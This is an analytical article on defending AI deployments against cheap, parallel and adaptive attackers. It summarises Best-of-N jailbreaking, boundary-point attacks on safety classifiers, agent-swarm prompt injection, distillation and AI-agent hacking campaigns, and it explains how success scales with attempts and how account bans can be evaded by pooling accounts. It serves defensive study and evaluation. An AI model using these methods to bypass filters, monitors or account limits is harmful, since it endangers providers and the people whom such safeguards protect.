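# Defending AI deployments against many low-cost parallel attackers

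## What changes when attackers are many and cheap

A company that opens an AI model to the public has to defend it against people who want to misuse it, deceive it, copy it or break into the machines that run it. The methods for doing so come largely from ordinary computer security, where defenders could long assume that a serious attack would take a skilled person many hours. That assumption is becoming less reliable because AI agents, models that run in a loop and use tools without a person directing every step, now do much of the attacker's work. *Disrupting AI espionage*, Anthropic's account of a spying operation that used its own model, lists this autonomy among the features the attack relied on. Defenders now need to know which defences designed for a few costly attackers still work when an attempt costs almost nothing.

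### The deployment and its attackers

A deployment is an AI model in use, together with the systems and staff that support it. Users reach the model through accounts, which usually carry a payment method and a limit on requests. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. Many filters are classifiers, separate models that mark inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden. The model may have tools, and it may read outside material such as web pages, mail or code. Monitoring software keeps flags, which are records that a classifier or monitor marked a request as suspicious. Most monitors evaluate one request or one account at a time, while a cross-account monitor evaluates requests from several accounts together. Staff read some of the flags, close accounts and repair flaws. The deployment also includes the servers, the access keys and the files that hold the model.

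An attempt is one try at getting past this defence, and N is the number of attempts. Per-attempt success, p, is the chance that a single attempt gets past the whole defence. If an attempt must pass several defences, each one is a layer, n is the number of layers, and q is the chance that one layer fails to stop an attempt. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations, accounts or weeks that a defence wrongly marks as attacks. It limits how strict any layer can be, because a company with millions of honest customers cannot reasonably lock out one in a hundred of them.

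Four kinds of attacker matter here, and they want different things.

Some attackers are users seeking help that the model should refuse. An input that gets them this help is called a jailbreak. According to Claims Journal (2026), Russian-speaking hackers used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to help them break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. Satter reports for Reuters that the security company Gambit Security found the hackers got the assistant to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by falsely claiming that the hacking was a simulation.

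Other attackers never hold an account. They use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that someone else's agent will read. Publishing a web page with hidden instructions costs almost nothing, and every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt.

In a distillation campaign, attackers query a model en masse, usually through networks of accounts, and train another model on its answers. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of doing this on an "industrial scale". The harm comes from the total number of answers collected, even if each one is harmless.

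Finally, some attackers avoid the model's refusals by targeting the infrastructure around it. In April 2026, a group of hobbyists gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then closed to the public, on its launch day. Risky Bulletin's *There are now SIM-Farm-as-a-Service providers* (2026) attributes this to a contractor's leaked credentials and some correct guesses about where the model was running. Anthropic said the group ran no malicious prompts.

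A campaign is all the attempts that serve one attacker's goal, whichever accounts they come from. A campaign for a single forbidden answer needs only one success, but a distillation campaign needs a great many, so a p that is alarming for the first can be tolerable for the second.

### Cheap, parallel, and different from one another

Accounts of AI-driven attacks tend to conflate three properties: attempts can be cheap, they can run in parallel, and they can differ from one another, either because the attacker varies them from the start or learns along the way. Any of these can occur without the others, and they strain different defences.

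In February 2026, Amazon described a low-cost, parallel campaign in which a small group, possibly one person, broke into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries within five weeks (The Star, *Hackers used AI to breach 600 firewalls in weeks, Amazon says*, 2026). The attackers exploited simple sign-in credentials and single-factor authentication. They would not have needed to learn as they went, because trying the same few tricks everywhere will find the owners who skipped basic precautions.

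Many attacking agents form a swarm when they work in parallel and share information or divide the work. NDTV describes one such operation, CyberStrikeAI, in which 44 agents covered stages from reconnaissance to writing reports and ran the same process against at least 19 organisations in October 2026. NDTV cautions that the use of AI does not show that every stage ran without a person, and the same caution applies to most of these cases.

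An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on the responses to earlier ones. A single attacker with a small budget can do this if they get some feedback.

Why does the difference between attempts matter so much? Take a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same input, and a trick that has one chance in a thousand of being the kind the filter misses. An attacker who sends that trick a million times has learned everything there is to learn from the first try. In 999 cases out of 1,000 all million attempts fail, and in the remaining case all million succeed. Now suppose the attacker sends a million different tricks, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance and none bearing on the others. The expected number of successes is 1,000 in both cases, but in the second the attacker is practically certain to get some. Attempts of this sort, which differ enough for the failure of one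 to say nothing about the next, are independent attempts, and the chance of at least one breach grows with their number. (Language models complicate the picture a little. They usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal once and an answer the next time.)

Real campaigns fall somewhere between these extremes, as an attack on a university in East Asia shows. The agents collected about 80 real usernames and tried more than 30,000 credential combinations over six hours, but none worked, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), which draws on Amazon's investigation. Each guess was different, but they all depended on somebody on the list having a guessable password, so they amounted to far fewer than 30,000 independent attempts. The agents then turned to an AI application for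 medical images on the university's servers, found a previously unreported flaw, and went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

### The attacker's sum

Let V be the value of a success to the attacker and c the cost of an attempt. An attempt is worth making if

p × V > c,

which is the same as saying that V must exceed c/p. A defence that halves p therefore discourages an attacker exactly as much as one that doubles c.

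Attackers seem to reason in roughly this way. Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against such attacks, writes that they now choose targets by the ratio of effort to outcome and prefer throughput to sophistication. It argues that they have little reason to use an expensive unknown flaw where a stolen login would work. This is Cloudflare's interpretation of attackers' motives and isn't based on measured values of p or V. The best case with actual numbers is a campaign from autumn 2026.

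That campaign ran on Cairn, an open-source platform that divides a task among AI agents and lets them share results on a common board. Its author says it was not meant for attacks. In October 2026, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reported that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen exposed Cairn installations in malicious use and watched their operators at work. The most active operator was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began using agents on 25 September to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that the hacker spent about $5,000 on tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge.

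That comes to roughly $4 a site. About one in twelve sites was breached, so each breach cost at most $50. By the calculation above, the campaign covered its token costs if the average breach was worth more than that. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) puts NorForge's average cost per task, including failures, at about $5, with about 10% of tasks succeeding. This also works out to $50 per success, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since both figures come from NorForge.

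Fagerland had no usage data, and TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the figure is an estimate, not a confirmed bill. It covers only the AI, as Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* points out, so it excludes servers and the operator's time. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, a breach would have cost $500, probably less than a professional tester charges for a day. The value of the breaches is much harder to estimate, and some may have been worth nothing. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere, which makes farm machinery, saw no sign of access to sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support material.

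The case gives a price for parallel attack, but the targets were ordinary company websites, so it is no evidence of how well AI deployments hold up. The one-in-twelve figure is an average over sites of very different quality, not the p of any particular site. Most of the sites might have withstood a hundred more attempts or fallen to the second one.

A second Cairn campaign shows how much such rates depend on what is counted. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports on 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, in which the attackers got in or took data at 10. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals reached within a stated number of attempts, and these attackers did not limit themselves to one attempt per target. They appear to have returned with a stronger model to targets that had held out, and for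 at least one target they had given the agents intelligence beforehand. The two campaigns also differed in their choice of targets and definition of success, so their rates do not show which attackers were more skilled.

### What still restrains an attacker when attempts cost nothing

Let c fall to zero in the sum. Any p above zero now seems to justify an attempt, and another after it, without end. In practice an attacker still faces limits, and one can add the most important of them to the formula. If d is the chance that a defender detects the attempt, and L what detection costs the attacker, an attempt is worth making when

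p × V > c + d × L.

When c is zero, the only remaining deterrent is d × L, the probability of detection times what the attacker loses if detected. That loss can be a closed account, a technique that stops working once defenders know it, or an arrest. For an attacker abroad with a disposable account, L may be close to zero, and detection then restrains the attacker only if it also stops the attempt.

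The number of accounts an attacker has also limits how many attempts they can make, however cheap each attempt is. If the provider closes each account after 20 attempts, an attacker with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts. The attacker then needs another account to continue, so the price of a new account becomes the main constraint.

The remaining limit is time. AI has loosened the limit on the operator's own hours, which, as Help Net Security observes, used to cap how many targets one attacker could work on at once. But each attempt by an agent still takes time, during which defenders may notice it, close the flaw or cancel the stolen password. Successful intrusions in the campaign against online shops took around 23 hours each. A hundred of them come to some 2,300 hours of work, and the campaign had been running for only about 500, so agents must have worked in parallel. An opinion column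 in SC Media argues that expertise used to act as a "natural rate limiter" on attacks and that AI has removed the constraints of both time and talent, which overstates the change in time.

### Six defences and what they assume

A deployment is a fixed target that answers anyone with an account, and the attacker chooses when to attack. Six defences are usual for such a target, and each relies on an often unstated assumption about the attacker.

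Filters block requests or answers that resemble known attacks. They rely on the next attempt looking something like earlier ones, and on the attacker seeing few of the filter's decisions before giving up.

Patching, or repairing flaws as they are discovered, relies on defenders closing holes faster than attackers find new ones. Those who have studied the Cairn attacks disagree on whether this still holds. Unit 42, the research team that documented the 25 operations, found mostly old and familiar flaws. It concludes that AI has made attacks more numerous but not more complex, so patching still works. Gambit Security, which investigated a campaign against online retailers, thinks fast patching is no longer enough and wants companies to prove they can restore their most important systems while under attack. The unreported flaw at the university fits Gambit's view better, but it is a single case.

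Banning an account works only if losing it sets the attacker back or the provider can recognise the same person behind the next account. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, only a subset of its bans over that period.

Deterrence by cost tries to raise c directly. In Express Computer's *Nation-state actors and cybercriminals shift from ‘Breaking In’ to ‘Logging In’*, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, describes the goal as an internet on which it is "more difficult and expensive for hackers to operate". This assumes that attackers pay their own bills, but an attacker who uses a stolen key to an AI provider runs up costs for the key's owner. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*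 (2026) describes a mass theft of credentials in which such keys were the largest single category.

Secrecy keeps attackers from knowing how the filters work or where a restricted model is running. Defenders who rely on it assume that guesses are few or expensive. The hobbyists who reached Mythos guessed on launch day where it was running, though they also had a contractor's credentials.

Human review depends on suspicious cases arriving no faster than people can read them, and on reviewers being able to tell which ones deserve their time. Amazon advises defenders to automate responses to reliable detections and have people oversee the outcomes, because agents act faster than many security teams can sort their alerts. Nicholas Butts of Microsoft told NDTV that he wants AI to give defenders speed and scale too, with humans still in charge of trust and decisions. It has also become harder to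 sort cases by the attacker's apparent skill. Among the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so reviewers can no longer infer much about an attacker from a long list of techniques.

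## How the chance of a breach grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who can afford N attempts often needs only one of them to succeed. Suppose the attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, two in a row fail with chance (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N fail with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

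If a defence stops 9,999 attempts in 10,000, each attempt has a probability p = 0.0001 of succeeding. An attacker who gets 1,000 attempts out of 50 short-lived accounts then has a 9.5% chance of breaking through. The chance rises to about 63% with 10,000 attempts and about 95% with 30,000.

When p is small, the chance of at least one breach depends almost entirely on N × p, because (1 − p)^N is then very close to e^(−Np). Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore only forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of a breach. This is a large gain for the defender if each attempt takes a skilled person a day. If each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, it mostly delays the attacker and makes them pay for any extra accounts they need.

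### Why measured curves are flatter

The formula holds for one goal and a defence that stays the same. Tests of AI models usually cover a list of goals, such as a hundred forbidden requests, and report the share the attacker achieved within N attempts. That share rises much more slowly than the formula suggests, because the attacker achieves the easy goals early and is left with the hard ones.

A standard way to describe the differences is to let p follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density f(p) is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) and its mean is a/(a + b). A small a puts many goals close to p = 0. Since a goal with success chance p survives N attempts with chance (1 − p)^N, the share of goals still unbroken, S(N), is the average of that quantity over the distribution:

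S(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second bracket approaches N^(−a), which leaves

S(N) ≈ C × N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor, 10^a. It arises because, after N attempts, most goals with p well above 1/N have been broken and most with p well below 1/N have not. Under a Beta distribution, the share of goals with p below 1/N is roughly proportional to (1/N)^a.

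The effect is large. For example, two systems can both have a mean p of 1%, but in one every goal has exactly that p, while in the other p varies across goals, following a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution.

| Attempts per goal | Goals broken, equal p | Goals broken, Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically all | 50% |

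One attempt per goal is too few to distinguish these systems. Both also release the same number of forbidden answers on average, about ten per 1,000 attempts, but in the second system most of those answers come from a small group of weakly defended goals that are breached repeatedly. An attacker who wants one particular answer would much prefer to face the first system, while one who will accept whatever is easiest to get does equally well against either.

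### Best-of-N and the dispute over its curve

The best-known measurements of such curves are in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, from December 2024. Hughes, Price and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse. They sent a model up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, stopping when one drew a harmful answer. A language model graded the answers, and people reviewed every answer it flagged. An incomplete answer counted as a success if it gave the user relevant information. The attack was about as simple as an automated attack can be, because it did not use the model's responses to shape later versions.

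Under repeated attempts, GPT-4o complied with 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%. When asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 0.6% of the requests (one of 159) and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. A run of 100 samples on GPT-4o, enough to get it to comply with half the requests, cost $9.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the flattening. After 100 samples, the attack had succeeded on 41% of the requests. If every request had the same p, it would be about 0.5%, and the attack would have succeeded on nearly all of them after 1,000 samples. Instead, it had still failed on 22% after 10,000.

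When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful altered prompt again, it drew a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so much of the variation between attempts came from the model's random choice of words. Altering the prompt still helped much more than repeating it. With 500 text samples, altered versions drew harmful answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as the plain wording did, depending on the model. With the model's randomness set to zero, repeating the plain wording hardly helped.

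The percentages describe models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced several times. The conference version, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), adds that the method worked similarly well on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The shape of the curve probably applies to newer models better than the percentages do, and most later work is about the shape.

Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the attack success rate falls roughly as a power of N. When attacks have succeeded on most goals, this quantity nearly equals the unbroken share, so the finding matches the derivation above. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using the same jailbreak data, they confirmed that each request's chance of survival shrinks exponentially, as the simple formula predicts.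 They then proved that the average over requests follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only if it does. A Beta distribution can meet this condition, as can other distributions.

Their result also explains an exception, the small open model Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law allows. Every request on the list succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of requests that almost never succeed to slow the rise.

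Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the right kind of tail turns up so often because people who design benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are keener to report striking patterns. If that's right, the exponent depends partly on how the benchmark's prompts were chosen, and a defender has little reason to expect the same exponent for real attackers' requests.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. It models p as log-normal across requests, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises slowly as N grows instead of staying constant. Biroli fitted this distribution to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, and it predicted the results at 10,000. The evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion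 parameters. Most of it involves adding noise to the numerical form of the input, which customers of a hosted model cannot access.

The dispute matters for extrapolation because, if the exponent does grow, a curve fitted to a few hundred attempts makes a system look safer at large N than it is. When Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 text samples to predict the result at 10,000, their forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates. That fits the log-normal account, though a curve can bend for other reasons. One is that any list of goals is finite, so the curve steepens once N is large enough to reach the hardest goal.

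### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Few companies can afford 10,000 attempts on every goal before every release. SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimates the result from far fewer. The tester makes n attempts on each goal, say 100, and counts the successes. From these counts the method estimates a and b. It then extends the curve from the last measured point:

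S(N) = S(n) × (n/N)^a.

If 25% of goals remain unbreached after 100 attempts and a is 0.37, then about 11% (25% × 0.1^0.37) should remain unbreached after 1,000.

Most of the benefit comes from the middle step, in which SABER uses the whole set of counts to estimate how many of the goals with no observed successes have a low but nonzero p. A goal with a true p of 0.5%, for example, has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of showing none in 1,000. Taking each goal's observed success rate as its p would give a goal with no successes in 100 attempts p = 0, which implies that no number of further attempts would breach it.

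To check the method, Feng and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and had two automated judges grade the answers. Each of the 12 combinations covered the same 159 HarmBench requests. They made 10,000 attempts per request to get reliable true values, but gave SABER only 100 of them. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In one combination that used random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true figure was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the shortcut predicted 77.2%.

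Those are good results for such a small test, but they cover only a tenfold extrapolation. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, which is worse for a defender and is what one would expect if Biroli is right. The basic model also assumes that attackers eventually achieve every goal. Feng and colleagues give a variant in which some share of goals has p = 0, so that the curve levels off. 100 attempts are little help in estimating that share, because a goal that attackers can never achieve looks the same as one they achieve once in 50,000 attempts.

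SABER's measurements also show that the ranking of attacks can change as attempts accumulate. Feng and colleagues highlight two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. A trained attack model did better on the first attempt, but random text changes had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and the trained model on 75.2%.

The fitted parameters imply that a system that is safer against one attempt can be less safe against many, which is worrying for a defender choosing between systems. Under random text changes, with HarmBench's own classifier as judge, the fitted mean success rate for a single attempt is about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looks nearly three times as safe on a one-attempt test. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts, and after 1,000 the measured success rates are 97.6% for Llama and 92.6%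 for GPT-4.1-mini. Few requests are very easy to get past Llama, but few are very hard either (the fitted parameter *a* is 0.81 for Llama and 0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini).

This flip from safer to weaker deserves little weight, because the two models are practically level at 1,000 attempts with the other judge (88.0% and 88.6%) and neither of the other attacks produces such a flip. But Llama's lead at one attempt shrank to almost nothing under both judges, which is reason enough not to choose a system on its first-attempt score.

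### From one attacker to a deployment's traffic

The flat curve describes an attacker who keeps trying for the same goal. A deployment serves many people with different goals, and some of them may try only once. If the i-th request has its own success chance p_i, the chance that at least one of N requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_N).

If each attacker's goal is drawn independently from the same mix, only the mean of p matters and the expression reduces to the simple formula, as Feng and colleagues also derive. In the second system in the table, where p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, one attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen goal has a 37% chance of success. If 1,000 attackers each make one attempt at a goal of their own, at least one of them is almost certain to get a forbidden answer. Having many hard goals protects those goals but does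 little to keep the whole deployment free of breaches.

Harmless traffic lowers the share of requests that are attacks, but not the chance of a breach. If a deployment receives a million requests a day, one in 10,000 is an attack and the mean p is 1%, an average of one attack a day succeeds, and the chance of at least one success on any given day is again about 63%.

This calculation requires a reliable mean, which a small test may not supply. A few rare phrasings with a very high p can account for most of the risk yet never appear among a thousand test questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what such a test misses. They used the elicitation probability of a query, their term for the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured and compared between queries even when every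 observed answer was a refusal.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers computed how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each question. They then made forecasts from a small sample, usually 100 to 1,000 questions, and compared the forecasts with the results for the remaining questions.

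The worst of 1,000 questions gives an idea of what a one-in-a-thousand question looks like. To estimate roughly what a one-in-100,000 question looks like, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the sample, transform each into −log(−log p), fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend the line to rarer questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line this far out.

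The tail method, which fits a curve to only the most dangerous questions, used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000. Its forecast came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse cases. It was also used to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among as many as 500,000 questions. Working from 1,000 questions, it was off by a factor of about 20 on average, while a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the questions was off by a factor of about 300. The simpler method's forecast for the worst question was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

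An error of a factor of 20 is still large. A company could probably tell a daily failure from a yearly one, but not from a weekly one. The experiments also showed that the overall risk can be high even when no single question is very likely to draw the harmful answer, because many small chances add up. A company that tests only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

The forecasts assume that the test questions and the later traffic come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or when attackers adapt to refusals. They also did not check forecasts for traffic more than a thousand times larger than the sample, so applying the method to billions of requests extends it beyond the range they tested. They suggest running it continuously on live traffic, which would at least let a provider update the estimate as requests change.

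SABER focuses on the goals with the lowest p, which determine how long a system can hold out against a persistent attacker. This method focuses on the other end of the same distribution, the queries with the highest p, which largely determine how soon a breach occurs in ordinary traffic.

### What a single-attempt score is worth

A score from one attempt per goal estimates the mean of p. That is the right number for predicting how many of a given volume of similar attacks will succeed, and so how many incidents staff will have to handle. It is of very little use for predicting how many goals a persistent attacker will reach.

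Two defences of the same model can stop very different shares of single attempts and still fail on about as many goals when attempts are repeated. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. When the model judged each request before answering, it stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the roughly 20 that got through achieved 12 of the goals. A separate classifier stopped 95.6%, and the roughly 440 that got through achieved 10. Had those 440 been spread randomly across the goals, they would have achieved about 99, but nearly all of them fell on the same few. The first defence's failure rate on single attempts was about one-twentieth of the classifier's, but the difference between 12 and 10 goals is too small to show which is better against an attacker who keeps trying.

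If n independent attempts all fail, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. One failed attempt at each of 159 goals is therefore compatible with a mean p of nearly 2%. To show that p is below one in 10,000 for a single goal, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a success.

Those attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that an early version of one of their own tests used the same prompt every time with the model's randomness switched off, so a hundred attempts were just one attempt repeated. They recommend counting the distinct responses. A low count is a warning but doesn't prove a fault, since a filter that blocks everything with the same message will also produce one.

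The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In another of their tests, attacks succeeded on 67 of 100 goals by the usual standard, but only 24 of those 67 produced an answer with specific, usable detail. The lower figure matters more to a defender worried about serious harm, though one worried about embarrassment may care about the higher one.

It is more useful to report the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach, say, 95% of the goals, because a defender can compare it directly with the number of attempts that accounts and rate limits allow. Feng and colleagues show that SABER can estimate this number too. In one case, it predicted 466 attempts per goal from a sample of 200, and the true number was 484. The test need not be large. With about 800 attempts in total, they got their best predictions from ten attempts at each of 80 goals, slightly better than from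 20 attempts at each of 40.

Even the full curve describes only one method of attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a second known technique, they needed 274 samples instead of 6,000 to break 74% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The defence was the same in both cases, and neither attack adapted to refusals.

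## What learning and coordination add to numbers

Most of the curves above come from random rewording, which ignores how the target responds. Members of a swarm may also learn from the target's answers and share what they learn, and each may be a skilled model. Reported swarm attacks usually combine these advantages with large numbers, so a defender can't tell from a high success rate what to fix. If attacks succeed because of the number of attackers, limits on accounts should help. If they succeed because of feedback, a provider can reveal less or look for signs that attackers are learning from it. A provider has little control over the attacking model's skill, at least when the model runs on someone else's machines.

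### Feedback from the target

Feedback lets an attacker solve a problem piece by piece. A lock with four dials of ten digits takes up to 10,000 blind tries, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 are enough. When attackers don't learn, each failure is evidence that the goal is hard, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds tends to fall as failures mount. That chance can rise if they learn from their failures, and a defender who extrapolates from the first hundred attempts will then underestimate the risk.

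An attacker often learns only whether a deployed filter blocked a request, which is one bit of information per query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be enough to get past a filter. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Their fully automated attack targeted the November 2025 versions of two defences against biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In an earlier contest, about 3,700 hours of human effort against Anthropic's classifiers produced only one universal jailbreak, meaning a jailbreak that works across forbidden questions rather than on a single question.

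The automated attack found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. It raised the average score for specific technical detail in answers to new questions from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with some basic follow-up prompting. The attack on OpenAI's classifier took 800,000 queries, cost about $210, and brought the average to 75.6%. Taking the best result within 50 queries per question raised the scores to 80.4% for Anthropic (with the follow-up prompting) and 94.3% for OpenAI.

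These averages exclude empty answers, so they measure the quality of the answers that came back, not how often one came back. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for a wider audience, gives the same averages without mentioning this exclusion. The questions also differed somewhat between the two companies, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

A query cost about a twentieth of a cent in the first case and half that in the second. Learning made so many cheap queries useful. In a trial against a much weaker classifier, the attack succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while random variation in the style of Best-of-N made no progress. The results also transferred to questions that weren't used in the search, so an attacker can spread the fixed cost of learning across many questions. For 100 forbidden questions, that cost comes to $3.30 per question, plus a few queries each.

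However, the attack sets off many flags, and Davies and colleagues ran it on accounts exempt from bans. If half of the 660,000 queries raised a flag and the provider closed every account at its hundredth flag, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts and would have to pool the results from all of them. At a dollar each, the accounts would cost ten times as much as the queries. Davies and colleagues conclude that defenders need to monitor traffic in bulk, since judging each exchange alone is unlikely to stop such an attack.

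The $330 also leaves out the expertise required. The attack took months to develop, and according to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack got past only the classifiers, so the researchers had to add a jailbreak found by people to get past the model's own refusals. Both companies have since developed countermeasures. The $330 is therefore the cost of using a finished tool against the defences of late 2025, though an attacker who has such a tool doesn't have to develop it again.

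Learning also requires feedback that tracks what the attacker wants. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a swarm from five copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough for consumer hardware. Each copy had its own line of attack, all of them shared a memory of what had worked, and the best attacks from each of 15 rounds fed into the next. Another language model scored the answers. The success rate rose from 33% in the first two rounds to 73% in the last against GPT-4o, and from 7% to 47% against Claude Sonnet 4.

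One of the researchers then read every answer that had counted as a success and kept only those with concrete, usable steps. Over all 225 attacks on each model, this lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 60.9% to 45.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 40.0% to zero. The scoring model had often counted Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance, so over 15 rounds the swarm seems to have become better at eliciting refusals that looked like answers.

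The zero depends on a strict standard, applied once by one person who kept no record of the individual decisions. Two automated graders using a published rubric put Claude's rate of harmful answers at 11.6% and 4.9%, and GPT-4o's at 42.7% and 44.0%. By these grades, GPT-4o still gave harmful answers about four to nine times as often as Claude, compared with 1.5 times in the original scores. Both models are now outdated, but the scoring problem isn't specific to them. Real attackers who lack the knowledge to check a dangerous answer also have trouble judging whether an attempt worked, and they may base their next attempts on a false success.

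### The skill of the attacking model

Prompt injection gives attackers a clearer signal, because the target agent either carries out the planted instruction or doesn't. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks that people had devised in the Gray Swan Arena, a public contest, succeeded when testers replayed them against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The replays tested only old attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) looked for new ones in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

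These Google DeepMind researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to complete a task, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker's text appears in the result of the agent's last tool call. An attack succeeds if the agent next makes an unrelated call chosen by the attacker, such as recording someone's blood pressure, and gets the details almost exactly right. Many of these calls are harmless in themselves, so the test measures whether an agent obeys planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger.

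The attackers were eight teams of two agents. Each agent had 20 tries at a scenario, for a maximum of 320 across all teams. Agents could post notes on their team's board, read summaries of the other teams' notes, and see a ranking of the best attempts so far. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every try.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
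|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Only the attacking model differs between the first two columns of figures. The number of agents, number of tries and means of sharing notes are the same, so the difference in results is due to the model's skill, including its skill at using the notes. The difference is large for the middling targets and doesn't grow steadily from one model to the next. Average resistance across all seven targets was 42% against both Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 23% against Gemini 4 Argon.

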